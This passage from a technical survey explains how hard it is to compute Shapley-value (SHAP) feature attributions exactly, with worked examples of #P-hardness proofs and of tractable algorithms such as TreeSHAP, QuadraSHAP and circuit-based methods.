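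These results show that equal weights are not always best for finding a small set of inputs that reproduces a prediction, but they don't show which inputs the model mechanically uses. AUP is calculated with the conditional value function, so a good proxy can do well even if the model never uses it. Kwon and Zou also compare the two methods on images of handwritten digits, where WeightedSHAP highlights the last stroke of a nine and SHAP does not. They chose these images because the methods differed strongly on them, so the images don't show how common such differences are.

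Changing the weights can also fix some of the relevance counterexamples. In the four-input classifier, $x_4$ has a leave-one-out value of 0 and the other inputs have −1/2 each, so putting all the weight on the largest coalitions gives the right ranking. New weights cannot fix the switch, because the average contribution of $x_1$ at (1,1,1) is 0 for every coalition size. Its score is therefore 0 whatever the weights, and only a different value function can give $x_1$ a nonzero score.

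## Why exact computation is hard

The examples so far have three or four inputs, few enough to work out the value of every coalition. Twenty inputs have 1,048,576 coalitions. With fifty inputs, a computer that evaluates a million coalitions per second would need about 36 years to evaluate them all. Whether a shortcut exists depends on what we know about the value function.

### A value hidden in one coalition

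Suppose an algorithm can learn about the value function $v$ only by submitting a coalition $S$ and getting back $v(S)$. To compute even one Shapley value exactly, it must then query all $2^n$ coalitions.

Imagine an algorithm that outputs a score for input $i$ without having queried some coalition $T$. Add $\delta$ to $v(T)$ and leave all other values alone. Every query returns the same answer as before, so the algorithm outputs the same score. But the true score has changed by

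$$\delta\, w_{|T|-1} \ \text{ if } i \in T, \qquad -\delta\, w_{|T|} \ \text{ if } i \notin T,$$

where $w_s$ is the weight of a coalition of size $s$ in the Shapley formula. These weights are never 0, so the algorithm is wrong about at least one of the two value functions. *Local Shapley* (2026) uses the same kind of argument in data valuation, where the players are training examples. The change affects every input's score, as Liben-Nowell, Sharp and colleagues, in *Computing Shapley Value in Supermodular Coalitional Games*, point out, so one exact score takes as many queries as all $n$.

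But the change may be tiny. If $T$ contains 10 of 20 inputs, adding 1 to $v(T)$ raises the score of each member by 1/1,847,560 and lowers the score of every other input by the same amount. Only the very small and very large coalitions have much weight individually, and these are few enough for an algorithm to query. The lower bound therefore rules out exact answers but not good approximations.

The argument that every coalition must be queried also depends on treating $v$ as a black box. If $v$ is known to be a sum of separate contributions from each input, $n+1$ queries are enough, because changing the value of a single coalition would break that structure. Someone with the model's weights knows much more about $v$ than queries alone would show, and might be able to compute the scores without evaluating every coalition.

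### Voting games and counting problems

Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, studied games with short descriptions, because reading a table of all $2^n$ values already takes exponential time. They argued that a notion of fairness is in some way unfair if applying it takes a supercomputer.

Shapley values are easy to compute in one game where the players are cities. Each road between two cities earns some income, and a coalition is worth the total income of the roads between its members. Each road is an interaction between two players, who split its income equally, so a city's Shapley value is half the income from its roads. With fifty cities, there are at most 1,225 roads to count.

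Their other example is a weighted majority game, in which each player has a whole-number weight and a coalition is worth 1 if it holds more than half of the total weight, and 0 otherwise. The description is just as short, but the Shapley value is much harder to compute, because the answer to a counting problem can be worked out from it.

An exact Shapley value can be used to count the subsets of a list that sum to a given number. In a voting game where four players have weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a fifth has weight 1, a majority needs at least 6 of the 11 units. The fifth player therefore turns a losing coalition into a winning one exactly when the coalition's weight is 5. There are two such coalitions, {1,4} and {2,3}. Each has weight $w_2 = 1/30$ in the Shapley formula, so the fifth player's score is 2/30, and multiplying it by 30 recovers the count. Deng and Papadimitriou's proof does this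 for longer lists, chosen so that all subsets with the required sum have the same size.

Finding a subset with half the total is a typical NP problem: checking a proposed solution is fast, but no known polynomial-time algorithm always finds a solution or shows that none exists. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every NP problem. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding problems of counting solutions. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P. It is also NP-hard in this sense, because the number of solutions shows whether any exist. Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy.

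Both labels describe the worst case. The hard voting games have weights with many digits. An exact method by Matsui and Matsui, which Liben-Nowell and colleagues cite, takes time polynomial in the values of the weights, so it is efficient when the weights are small.

The result applies to machine learning because a weighted majority game is a linear classifier with inputs of 0 or 1, explained at $(1,\dots,1)$ with an all-zeros baseline. Computing exact baseline scores is therefore #P-hard even for a linear model with a threshold that turns its output into a yes or no.

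### Scores from expected outputs

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) shows how hard exact computation is for value functions that average over the absent inputs. It assumes that the inputs are independent, so that the conditional and interventional value functions agree, and that each input has finitely many possible values. Under these assumptions, for any model $f$ that runs in polynomial time, a polynomial-time method for computing the SHAP scores gives one for computing the expected output $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, and vice versa.

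Getting the expected output from the scores takes only efficiency:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)] = f(x) - \sum_i \phi_i.$$

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2023) observe in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* that, for a yes-or-no classifier whose $n$ binary inputs are equally likely to be 0 or 1, multiplying the average output by $2^n$ gives the number of input combinations the classifier accepts. The four-input classifier from the previous section returned 0 at (1,1,1,1), and its scores summed to −3/16. Its average output is therefore 3/16, so it accepts $16 \cdot 3/16 = 3$ of the 16 possible combinations.

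The converse is more surprising because it replaces a sum over exponentially many coalitions with a few expected outputs. An example is the score of $A$ at (1,1) in the model $A \cdot B$, where each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

First, remove $A$ from the problem. Let $D$ be the model's output with $A$ fixed at 1, minus its average output when $A$ is drawn at random:

$$D(B) = B - \tfrac{1}{2}B = \tfrac{1}{2}B.$$

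Because the inputs are independent, the marginal contribution of $A$ to any coalition is the expected value of $D$ given that coalition. This is 1/4 for the empty coalition and 1/2 for $\{B\}$. In a model with $n$ inputs, $A$ has $2^{n-1}$ marginal contributions, but the Shapley weights depend only on coalition size. We therefore need only the total $c_k$ of the contributions to coalitions of each size $k$, which leaves $n$ unknowns. In the example, $c_0 = 1/4$ and $c_1 = 1/2$. Suppose we don't know these totals and can only compute expected outputs.

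Next, choose a number $z > 0$ and change the probabilities of the remaining inputs. If an input takes its value in $x$ with probability $p$, raise this probability to

$$\frac{p + z}{1 + z}.$$

This is the same as fixing the input at its value in $x$ with probability $z/(1+z)$, and otherwise drawing it as before. Fixed inputs play the part of present ones, so a single draw also selects a random coalition. Any particular coalition of size $k$ comes up with probability $z^k/(1+z)^{n-1}$. If $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the expectation under the new probabilities, then

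$$(1+z)^{n-1}\, \mathbb{E}_z[D] = c_0 + c_1 z + \dots + c_{n-1} z^{n-1}.$$

The right-hand side is a polynomial in $z$ whose coefficients are the unknown totals.

Finally, evaluate the left-hand side for $n$ different values of $z$ and solve for the coefficients. With $z = 1$, the probability that $B = 1$ rises from 1/2 to 3/4, so $\mathbb{E}_1[D] = 3/8$ and the left-hand side is 3/4. With $z = 2$, the probability is 5/6, and the left-hand side is $3 \cdot 5/12 = 5/4$. This gives two equations:

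$$c_0 + c_1 = \tfrac{3}{4}, \qquad c_0 + 2c_1 = \tfrac{5}{4}.$$

Their solution is $c_1 = 1/2$ and $c_0 = 1/4$. With two inputs, both coalition sizes have weight 1/2, so the score of $A$ is 3/8, the same value found earlier by listing the coalitions.

The equations always have exactly one solution, because $n$ points determine a polynomial of degree $n-1$. Each value of $z$ requires two expected outputs of $f$, one with the scored input fixed and one with it drawn at random. For a model with 30 inputs, each score therefore requires 60 expected outputs instead of the values of more than a billion coalitions. When inputs are independent, any difficulty in computing SHAP comes from averaging the model's output, not from the number of coalitions.

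The argument does not apply to all Shapley values. Baseline scores, for example, sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, which takes two model evaluations to compute and carries no information about the expected output. *From Shapley Value to Model Counting and Back* (2023) proves a similar equivalence with counting for Boolean functions, but only for classes closed under replacing variables with ORs of new variables. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026) uses the SHAP equivalence to prove hardness for SHAP scores, but needs separate proofs to extend those results to other Shapley values.

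### Models with a hard expected output

Expected outputs are easy to compute for linear models and decision trees, among others, so their SHAP scores are easy to compute too if the inputs are independent. But Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that the expected output of logistic regression is #P-hard to compute, even when every input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and even though the model only passes a weighted sum through the function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ to get a probability.

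The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 show how the proof works. Give a logistic regression the weights 12, 24, 36 and 48 and an intercept of −66. Its output is then

$$\sigma\big(12(s - 5) - 6\big),$$

where $s$ is the sum of the numbers whose inputs equal 1. This is almost exactly 1 if $s$ is 6 or more, and almost exactly 0 if $s$ is 5 or less. Now pair each subset with its complement. If their sums differ, exactly one of the two sums is above 5, and if both are 5, neither is. The average output over all 16 subsets is therefore $(16 - P)/32$, where $P$ is the number of subsets that sum to 5. The average is 0.4375, so $P = 2$.

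Recovering the count this way takes extreme precision, because with 60 numbers, one more way to split the list into equal halves changes the average output by less than $10^{-18}$. An analyst who needs the average to only three decimal places can estimate it from a random sample.

The log-odds of a logistic regression are linear in the inputs, so their Shapley values are simple. A fast, exact way to convert them into Shapley values for the predicted probability would also give a fast way to solve every problem in #P.

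Computing exact Shapley values for a neural network with sigmoid units is at least as hard as for logistic regression, because a single sigmoid unit is a logistic regression. *Verified SHAP* (2026) therefore computes provable bounds on a network's Shapley values. For classifiers that combine $k$ decision trees, *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) gives an exact algorithm whose running time has $k$ in the exponent, and a hardness result suggesting that no algorithm can avoid this. The problem does not arise when a model averages the trees' numerical outputs, because Shapley values are linear and can be computed for each tree separately, then averaged.

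Shapley values can be hard to compute even when a model's inputs don't interact. A neural additive model is a sum of small networks that each read one input, so with independent inputs the Shapley value of input $i$ is $g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)]$, where $g_i$ is that input's network. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that computing these values can still be #P-hard. If a single input has exponentially many possible values, its network can encode a logical formula, and averaging the network's output amounts to counting the formula's solutions. If the input has only a few possible values, one can compute the average directly.

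### Dependent inputs

Correlation between inputs can also make conditional scores hard to compute, even for a very simple model. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a model that returns its input $X_0$ unchanged, with data that follow a naive Bayes distribution. In this distribution, the other inputs are independent of one another given $X_0$, as symptoms might be given a disease. They show that deciding whether the conditional score of $X_0$ exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard.

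The hard part here is adding up the conditional contributions. The model is simple, and the value of any single coalition is easy to compute. The expected output is the probability of the disease, and Bayes' rule quickly gives $v(S)$ for any set of symptoms. The interventional scores are easy too. If the patient has the disease, $X_0$ scores 1 minus the probability of the disease, and every symptom scores 0.

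Suppose the patient has the disease and all the symptoms. Each known symptom raises the log-odds of the disease by a fixed amount, so $v(S)$ for a set of symptoms $S$ is a logistic regression on the members of $S$. One can choose the probabilities so that the log-odds start at −66 and four symptoms add 12, 24, 36 and 48, which are 12 times 1, 2, 3 and 4. Then $v(S)$ is close to 1 if the numbers from 1 to 4 that correspond to the symptoms in $S$ sum to more than 5, and close to 0 otherwise. Adding $X_0$ to $S$ brings the value to 1, so its contribution is $1 - v(S)$.

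If the numbers had no equal split, $X_0$'s contributions to each set of symptoms and its complement would sum to 1. The two sets have the same Shapley weight, so $X_0$ would score 1/2. But for the equal split {1,4} and {2,3}, both contributions are 1, which raises the score to 8/15. Deciding whether the score is above 1/2 is therefore the same as deciding whether an equal split exists, which is NP-hard.

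Choosing a simpler model doesn't make exact computation easier, because this one is already as simple as possible. The result also applies to every family of distributions that can represent naive Bayes, including Bayesian networks and Markov networks.

Using the dataset itself as the distribution might seem easier, since it has only as many possible cases as rows. The conditional value $v(S)$ is then the model's average output over the rows that match $x$ on $S$, which takes one pass through the data. Yet exact scores are still #P-hard for a model that returns a single input. The proof uses a logical formula with one variable per row and one per column. A choice of column variables corresponds to a coalition, and the number of ways to complete it depends on how many rows match that coalition. Counting the formula's solutions therefore means adding up over all coalitions, and nobody knows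 how to do this efficiently. (The proof sets $v(S)$ to 0 if no row matches, which can happen only if $x$ is not in the dataset.)

This result matters for TreeSHAP's path-dependent setting, which its developers presented as a way to compute conditional expectations. Suppose a dataset contains the row (0,0) twice, (0,1) once, (1,0) once and (1,1) twice, and a tree splits on $X_1$ and then on $X_2$. If only $X_2$ is present, with value 0, two of the three matching rows are (0,0), so the conditional expectation is $\tfrac{2}{3} f(0,0) + \tfrac{1}{3} f(1,0)$. TreeSHAP instead gives each output a weight of 1/2, because half of all rows go down each branch of the first split. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that a tree can encode any dataset, so a version of TreeSHAP that computed these expectations exactly would solve a #P-hard problem.

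### Banzhaf values and other averages

*When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado, 2025) extends the reweighting argument for independent inputs from the Shapley value to every average whose weights depend only on coalition size. The totals $c_k$ are the same for all of these averages, so the same $2n$ expected outputs are enough, and only the weights in the last step change.

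They also prove the converse for every such average that gives the empty coalition a positive weight, including the Banzhaf value and the solo value. For the Shapley value, this direction follows immediately from efficiency. The Banzhaf value isn't efficient, so the proof computes the scores under $n$ different input distributions and solves another set of equations to recover the expected output.

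The leave-one-out value gives the empty coalition no weight, and it can be easy to compute even when every value that does give it weight is hard. For a logistic regression with 30 binary inputs, an exact leave-one-out value takes two model evaluations, one for each value of the removed input. A solo value also uses only one marginal contribution, but computing it exactly means averaging the model's output over all the other inputs, which is #P-hard. Barceló and colleagues leave open whether other averages that give the empty coalition no weight can also be easy to compute.

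Banzhaf values take less computation than Shapley values. At $z = 1$, each of the other inputs is present with probability 1/2, so all coalitions are equally likely and $\mathbb{E}_1[D]$ is the Banzhaf value. Computing it takes two expected outputs, however many inputs there are, and doesn't require solving any equations. In the model $A \cdot B$ it is 3/8, the same as the Shapley value. The saving is larger for scores that measure the interaction between two inputs. With 30 inputs, a Shapley-style interaction score takes 87 expected outputs by Barceló and colleagues' method, while a Banzhaf-style one takes four. But if even one expected output is too hard to compute, so are both kinds of score.

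### Additive and multiplicative error

An estimate $\hat\phi_i$ has additive error at most $\varepsilon$ if $|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \le \varepsilon$, and multiplicative error at most $\varepsilon$ if $|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \le \varepsilon\,|\phi_i|$. A multiplicative guarantee requires the estimate to be exactly 0 when the true score is 0, so an algorithm must distinguish zero from every nonzero score, however small.

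If an algorithm can only query a game as a black box, no polynomial number of queries can guarantee any multiplicative accuracy for a player's score, even if the algorithm uses randomness. Liben-Nowell and colleagues describe a game with an even number of players in which a coalition is worth 1 if it has more than half the players, or exactly half without player $i$. Player $i$ never changes the outcome, so its score is 0. If one coalition of exactly half the players, without $i$, has its value lowered to 0, player $i$ makes a difference to that coalition alone and its score becomes positive. Any multiplicative guarantee requires telling these two games apart. With 100 players, about $5 \times 10^{28}$ coalitions could be the changed one, and a million queries would find it with a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-23}$. But the change raises the score by only about $2 \times 10^{-31}$,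 so an estimate of 0 has a negligible additive error.

Having the model's formula doesn't always help. Arenas and colleagues study classifiers written in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an OR of ANDs such as "approve if income is high and there are no defaults, or if there is a guarantor". Counting the inputs that such a rule accepts is #P-hard, but a randomised algorithm can estimate the count to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time. This guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to SHAP scores, despite their equivalence with expected outputs, because each score is a difference between expected outputs. When two expected outputs are nearly equal, small percentage errors in each can produce a huge percentage error in their difference.

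Arenas and colleagues prove that, for any fixed $\varepsilon < 1$, no efficient algorithm can estimate these scores to within a multiplicative error of $\varepsilon$, unless every NP problem has an efficient randomised algorithm. Suppose we add "or $x$" to a DNF formula, where $x$ is a new input equal to 1. If the original formula is always true, $x$ never makes a difference and scores 0. Otherwise its score is positive. Such an estimate would therefore reveal whether the original formula is always true, which is as hard to decide as any NP problem.

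The result also holds for DNF formulas with no negations and at most two inputs in each AND, even though such a formula is always true only in trivial cases, so zero scores are not the only obstacle. The proof uses cliques, which are groups of nodes in a network that are all linked to one another. Each input stands for a node, and the formula is true if the selected nodes include an unlinked pair. The formula is therefore false exactly when the selected nodes form a clique, so if we again add "or $x$", the score of $x$ is a weighted count of cliques.

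It is NP-hard to tell a network with a clique of $m$ nodes from one whose largest clique has at most $m/3$ nodes. To create a large gap between the scores in these two cases, Arenas and colleagues replace each node with many linked copies, which multiplies the number of cliques far more if the network has a large one. With 10 nodes, $m = 6$ and 100 copies of each node, their bounds put the score above $10^{-124}$ in the first case and below $10^{-177}$ in the second. Even a crude multiplicative estimate would tell these scores apart, but an estimate with an additive error of 0.001 could be 0 for both.

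Ranking inputs by their scores can also be intractable. Arenas and colleagues prove, under the same assumption, that deciding which of two inputs has the higher score is intractable for DNF formulas without negations and with at most three inputs in each AND. Estimates within $\varepsilon$ of the true scores are guaranteed to order two inputs correctly only if their true scores differ by more than $2\varepsilon$.

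*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) concludes that a multiplicative guarantee for each score is not a reasonable goal in general, and instead measures error by how well the estimates solve a regression problem whose exact solution is the Shapley values. Random sampling can give additive guarantees when the value function has a limited range, but these become less useful as the number of inputs grows. An error of 0.01 is small for an input that scores 0.3, but if the scores of 1,000 inputs sum to 1, their average is 0.001, and the same error could be larger than most of them.

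## Models that allow exact computation

In a model that is a sum of functions of single inputs, such as a linear model, each input adds the same amount to every coalition it joins under a baseline or interventional value function, so any one of its marginal contributions is its exact Shapley value. Models with interactions take more computation, but several kinds have enough structure that their exact Shapley values can be computed without listing every coalition.

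### Interactions among at most k inputs

Suppose the value function has no interactions among more than $k$ inputs. In terms of unanimity games, this means that

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le k} a_T, \qquad \phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{a_T}{|T|}.$$

The second formula holds because the members of $T$ share the interaction $a_T$ equally. The values of small coalitions determine every $a_T$. For a pair, for example,

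$$a_{\{i,j\}} = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\emptyset).$$

Evaluating the coalitions with at most $k$ members is therefore enough, and for a fixed $k$ their number grows like $n^k$. With 50 inputs and $k = 2$, there are $1 + 50 + 1{,}225 = 1{,}276$ such coalitions, out of about $10^{15}$ in total.

*Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* (Hu and Wang, 2023) shows that using large coalitions can further reduce the number of coalition values needed. For $k = 2$, take any coalition $S$ without $i$, and let $S'$ contain all the other inputs except $i$. The score of $i$ is the average of its contributions to $S$ and $S'$. Every partner of $i$ belongs to exactly one of these coalitions, so the average includes half of each of $i$'s pairwise interactions. If $S$ is empty, this is the average of the solo value and the leave-one-out value, and all 50 scores take only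 102 coalition values. In $10AB + 4C$, this average gives $A$ the correct score of $(0 + 10)/2 = 5$. In $12ABC$, which has a three-way interaction, it gives $A$ a score of 6 instead of 4.

For $k = 3$ or $k = 4$, Hu and Wang use a weighted sum of an input's average contributions to coalitions of sizes 0, 1, $n-2$ and $n-1$. With 50 inputs, this requires 2,552 coalition values, compared with 251,176 for all coalitions of up to four members. This is useful in practice because a boosted ensemble of trees with a depth of at most 4 has no interactions among more than four inputs. When $k$ is unknown, Hu and Wang suggest raising it until the scores stop changing, which should work if the higher-order interactions are weak.

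A limit on the model's interactions also applies to the baseline and interventional value functions, because the value of a term that depends only on the inputs in $T$ is determined by which members of $T$ are present. It may not apply to the conditional value function, because correlation between inputs can create interactions that the model lacks. In the copied-input example, the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ has no interactions, but its conditional values are 0.5 with no inputs present, 1 with either input and 1 with both, which gives an interaction of $1 - 1 - 1 + 0.5 = -0.5$.

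### TreeSHAP, leaf by leaf

Deep trees can have interactions among many inputs, so limiting $k$ doesn't help much. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes Interventional TreeSHAP, which treats a tree's output as a sum over its leaves, where each leaf contributes its value if the example reaches it and 0 otherwise. Shapley values are linear, so the method can score each leaf separately, for one background example at a time, and add up the results. The original presentation had no full proof, but *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) later supplied one.

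Let $x$ be the explained example, $z$ a background example, and $c$ the value of a leaf. For a coalition $S$, the model receives the values in $x$ for the inputs in $S$ and the values in $z$ for the rest. Each test on the path to the leaf concerns one input. If both $x$ and $z$ fail a test, no coalition leads to the leaf. The same is true if an input must take its value from $x$ to pass one test and from $z$ to pass another. Otherwise, to reach the leaf, $a$ inputs must take their values from $x$ and $b$ inputs must take theirs from $z$. The remaining inputs are null players for this leaf, and dropping them does not change the other scores.

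The model reaches the leaf exactly when all $a$ inputs are present and all $b$ inputs are absent. One of the $a$ inputs therefore makes a difference only when it joins the other $a-1$ of them and none of the $b$ inputs. It then adds $c$. A coalition of size $a-1$ in a game with $a+b$ players has the Shapley weight

$$\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}.$$

One of the $b$ inputs makes a difference only when it joins the coalition of exactly the $a$ inputs. The model then no longer reaches the leaf, so the input's contribution is $-c$. Multiplying the leaf's value $c$ by the following weight gives the input's score:

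$$-\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}.$$

Suppose a leaf worth 12 requires high income, high savings and no guarantor. The applicant has high income, high savings and a guarantor, while the background person has low income, low savings and no guarantor. Then $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, and the weights are $1!\,1!/3! = 1/6$ and $-2!\,0!/3! = -1/3$. Income and savings score 2 each, and the guarantor scores −4. Listing the six joining orders confirms this. Income completes the requirements only in the order savings, income, guarantor, and the guarantor violates them in the two orders where it joins last. The scores sum to 0 because neither the applicant nor the background person reaches this leaf.

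The algorithm finds $a$ and $b$ for each leaf as it moves down the tree. Where $x$ and $z$ go the same way, it follows them. Where they diverge, it explores both branches, unless an earlier split has determined whether the input used at this split must come from $x$ or $z$. The software passes the contributions back up the tree and adds them at the splits, instead of updating every input's score at every leaf. According to *Explainable AI for Trees*, the running time is proportional to the product of the number of trees, the number of background examples, and the number of leaves per tree. For 500 trees with 16 leaves each and 100 background examples, that is 800,000 steps, regardless of the number of inputs.

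The results are exact for the chosen background examples, not for the population they come from. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) cites the software documentation's recommendation to use 100 to 1,000 examples, and notes that the algorithm becomes slow for even moderately large background datasets.

Laberge and Pequignot extend the proof to categorical inputs encoded as several columns of zeros and ones. All the columns for a person's occupation, for example, then count as one input and are added to a coalition together. The SHAP library did not support this grouping at the time.

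### The path-dependent variant

Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background dataset, because at a split on an absent input it weights each branch by the share of training examples that went down it. These weights account for what the present inputs imply about the absent one only if the tree split on those present inputs higher up.

As a result, the scores depend on how the tree arranges its splits. Take the six-row dataset from the previous section, with (0,0) and (1,1) twice each and (0,1) and (1,0) once each. Let the model be $X_1$ AND $X_2$, and explain its output at (1,1). One tree can compute this model by testing $X_1$ first, and another by testing $X_2$ first:

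| Value function | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{X_1\})$ | $v(\{X_2\})$ | $v(\{X_1,X_2\})$ | Score of $X_1$ | Score of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, $X_1$ tested first | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 5/12 | 1/4 |
| Path-dependent, $X_2$ tested first | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/4 | 5/12 |
| Conditional | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Interventional | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

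The two trees give the same output for every input, but their path-dependent rankings are opposite. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* explains that, in general, path-dependent scores come from a game that depends on the trained trees, while interventional scores depend only on the function the trees compute. That is a good reason to prefer the interventional setting, unless the scores are meant to describe the trees themselves.

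### The multilinear extension and product-form models

The leaf weights also follow from an integral that works for many other models. Let each input join at an independent random time between 0 and 1. All joining orders are then equally likely, and if input $i$ joins at time $t$, each other input is already present with probability $t$. The Shapley value is therefore

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 D_i(t)\,dt,$$

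where $D_i(t)$ is the expected marginal contribution of $i$ to a coalition that includes each other input independently with probability $t$. Guillermo Owen derived this formula in 1972 from the multilinear extension of a game,

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \sum_{S} v(S) \prod_{j \in S} t_j \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - t_j),$$

which is the expected value of the coalition when each input $j$ joins with its own probability $t_j$. $D_i(t)$ is the slope of $F$ in the direction of $t_i$ when all the probabilities equal $t$. At $t = 1/2$, it is the Banzhaf value. For one of the $a$ inputs of a tree leaf with value 1, it is the probability that the other $a-1$ are present and the $b$ inputs are absent, and

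$$\int_0^1 t^{a-1}(1-t)^b\,dt = \frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}.$$

The integral is most useful when $D_i(t)$ has a short formula. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, apply it to product games, in which each present input $j$ multiplies the value by a factor $u_j$ and each absent input multiplies it by 1. An input that is present with probability $t$ has an expected factor of $1 - t + t u_j$. Because the inputs join independently, these expected factors multiply:

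$$\phi_i = (u_i - 1) \int_0^1 \prod_{j \ne i} (1 - t + t u_j)\,dt.$$

If two inputs have factors 2 and 3, the full coalition is worth 6 and the empty one 1. The first input's score is $\int_0^1 (1 + 2t)\,dt = 2$ and the second's is $2\int_0^1 (1 + t)\,dt = 3$. They sum to the required total, $6 - 1 = 5$.

The integrand is a polynomial of degree $n-1$, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard numerical method, integrates it exactly by taking a weighted sum of its values at $n/2$ points, rounded up. For two inputs, the single point $t = 1/2$ is enough. Quadrature also avoids a step in the previous section's method for independent inputs, which solved equations for a polynomial's coefficients. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that this step can magnify rounding errors.

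A model fits this form if its output is a product of one factor per input, or a weighted sum of such products. Absent inputs can also have factors other than 1, taken from a baseline or from background examples. In the Cox model from survival analysis, for example, the relative risk of death at a given moment is a product of factors $e^{\beta_j x_j}$. The odds in a logistic regression have the same form, so computing their scores requires only an integral, even though computing scores for the probability is #P-hard.

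For thousands of inputs, even $n/2$ points are a lot. If the user allows an error of at most $\varepsilon$ per score, QuadraSHAP calculates in advance how many points are enough, which can be few when most factors are close to 1. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on a Cox model with 396,065 inputs, trained on DNA methylation data from 383 patients with brain tumours. Exact integration used 198,033 points and took 311 seconds per patient on a graphics processor. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, 41 to 53 points were enough, and the calculation took 0.36 seconds. The guarantee covers only the integration error. The scores also depend on the 30 background patients in the test, and a different 30 would probably change them by far more than $10^{-6}$.

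### Circuits

Arenas and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for computing Shapley values for yes-or-no classifiers expressed as decomposable and deterministic logical circuits, assuming that the inputs are independent. A circuit is decomposable if the branches of every AND gate share no inputs, and deterministic if no two branches of an OR gate can be true at once. Under these conditions, the algorithm can multiply probabilities at AND gates and add them at OR gates.

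One example is a rule for accepting conference papers. A paper must follow the guidelines and have either a deep theoretical result or both a new framework and nice applications. As stated, the rule is not deterministic, because a paper could satisfy both options. Adding "and no deep theoretical result" to the second option makes the rule deterministic without changing any decision.

The algorithm works from the inputs up to the final gate. For each gate it makes a list whose entry $k$ is the gate's expected output, summed over all coalitions of $k$ of its inputs. An input that equals 1 in the explained example, and equals 1 half the time in general, has the list (1/2, 1). At an OR gate, the algorithm adds the lists of the branches, after adjusting them to cover the same inputs. At an AND gate, a coalition of size $k$ takes some members from one branch and the rest from the other, so the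 lists multiply like polynomials. For $A$ AND $B$, this gives

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + z\right)\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + z\right) = \tfrac{1}{4} + z + z^2,$$

and the list is (1/4, 1, 1). To score an input, the algorithm makes the lists once with the input fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, then combines the differences using the Shapley weights. Suppose a paper has everything except a deep theoretical result, and each property is equally likely to be present or absent in general. Following the guidelines scores 23/64, the framework and the applications score 15/64 each, and the missing theoretical result scores −9/64.

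Decision trees with yes-or-no outputs are a special case of deterministic and decomposable circuits, and such a circuit can be exponentially smaller than any tree for the same classifier. Computing the scores is #P-hard if a circuit lacks either property. The DNF formulas in the previous section, for instance, are decomposable but not deterministic.

### Automata and tensor networks

The circuit algorithm requires independent inputs. Marzouk and colleagues allow certain dependent inputs for models that process their inputs one at a time. A weighted automaton keeps a vector of numbers and multiplies it by a matrix for each value it reads, so its output has the form

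$$f(x) = \alpha^{\top} A_{x_1} A_{x_2} \cdots A_{x_n} \beta.$$

One approach assumes that the data come from a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state can change from one input to the next and determines how likely each input value is. The probability of a whole example is then a product of matrices. Independent inputs are a special case, and so is the empirical distribution of any dataset, since the hidden state can be the row number.

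An interventional score sums over all coalitions and all possible background examples. Whether input $i$ is present ($s_i$) and what its background value is ($z_i$) affect only one factor $M_i$ of the product, so the sum can move inside:

$$\sum_{s, z} \prod_{i=1}^n M_i(s_i, z_i) = \prod_{i=1}^n \sum_{s_i, z_i} M_i(s_i, z_i).$$

Each $M_i$ combines a matrix from the automaton, a matrix from the hidden Markov model, and a counter for the coalition's size, which determines the Shapley weight. With 30 binary inputs, the left-hand side has about $10^{18}$ terms, while the right-hand side is a product of 30 matrices, each the sum of four matrices. The method also works for linear models, decision trees and averaged tree ensembles, since they can be rewritten as weighted automata. It extends TreeSHAP from datasets to hidden Markov models.

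*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) generalises this method to tensor networks, which represent a huge table of outputs by many small linked arrays. A network whose arrays form a chain is called a tensor train, and is like an automaton with different matrices for each input. Its scores can be computed in polynomial time. With enough processors, the time grows only with a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, because neighbouring matrices can be multiplied in pairs, so a product of 1,024 matrices takes ten rounds. Networks with more complicated links also have exact formulas, but these can take much longer to evaluate.

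### What makes exact scores easy or hard

Marzouk and colleagues compare models, input distributions and value functions. In this summary of their results for local scores, "hard" means that a polynomial-time algorithm would give one for every NP problem:

| Model | Baseline | Interventional, with independent inputs, a dataset or a hidden Markov model | Conditional, independent inputs | Conditional, dataset | Conditional, hidden Markov model |
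|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, averaged trees, weighted automata | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | hard | hard |
| Trees that vote | hard | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| Neural networks with sigmoid units | hard | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| Recurrent networks with ReLU units | hard | hard | hard | not covered | hard |

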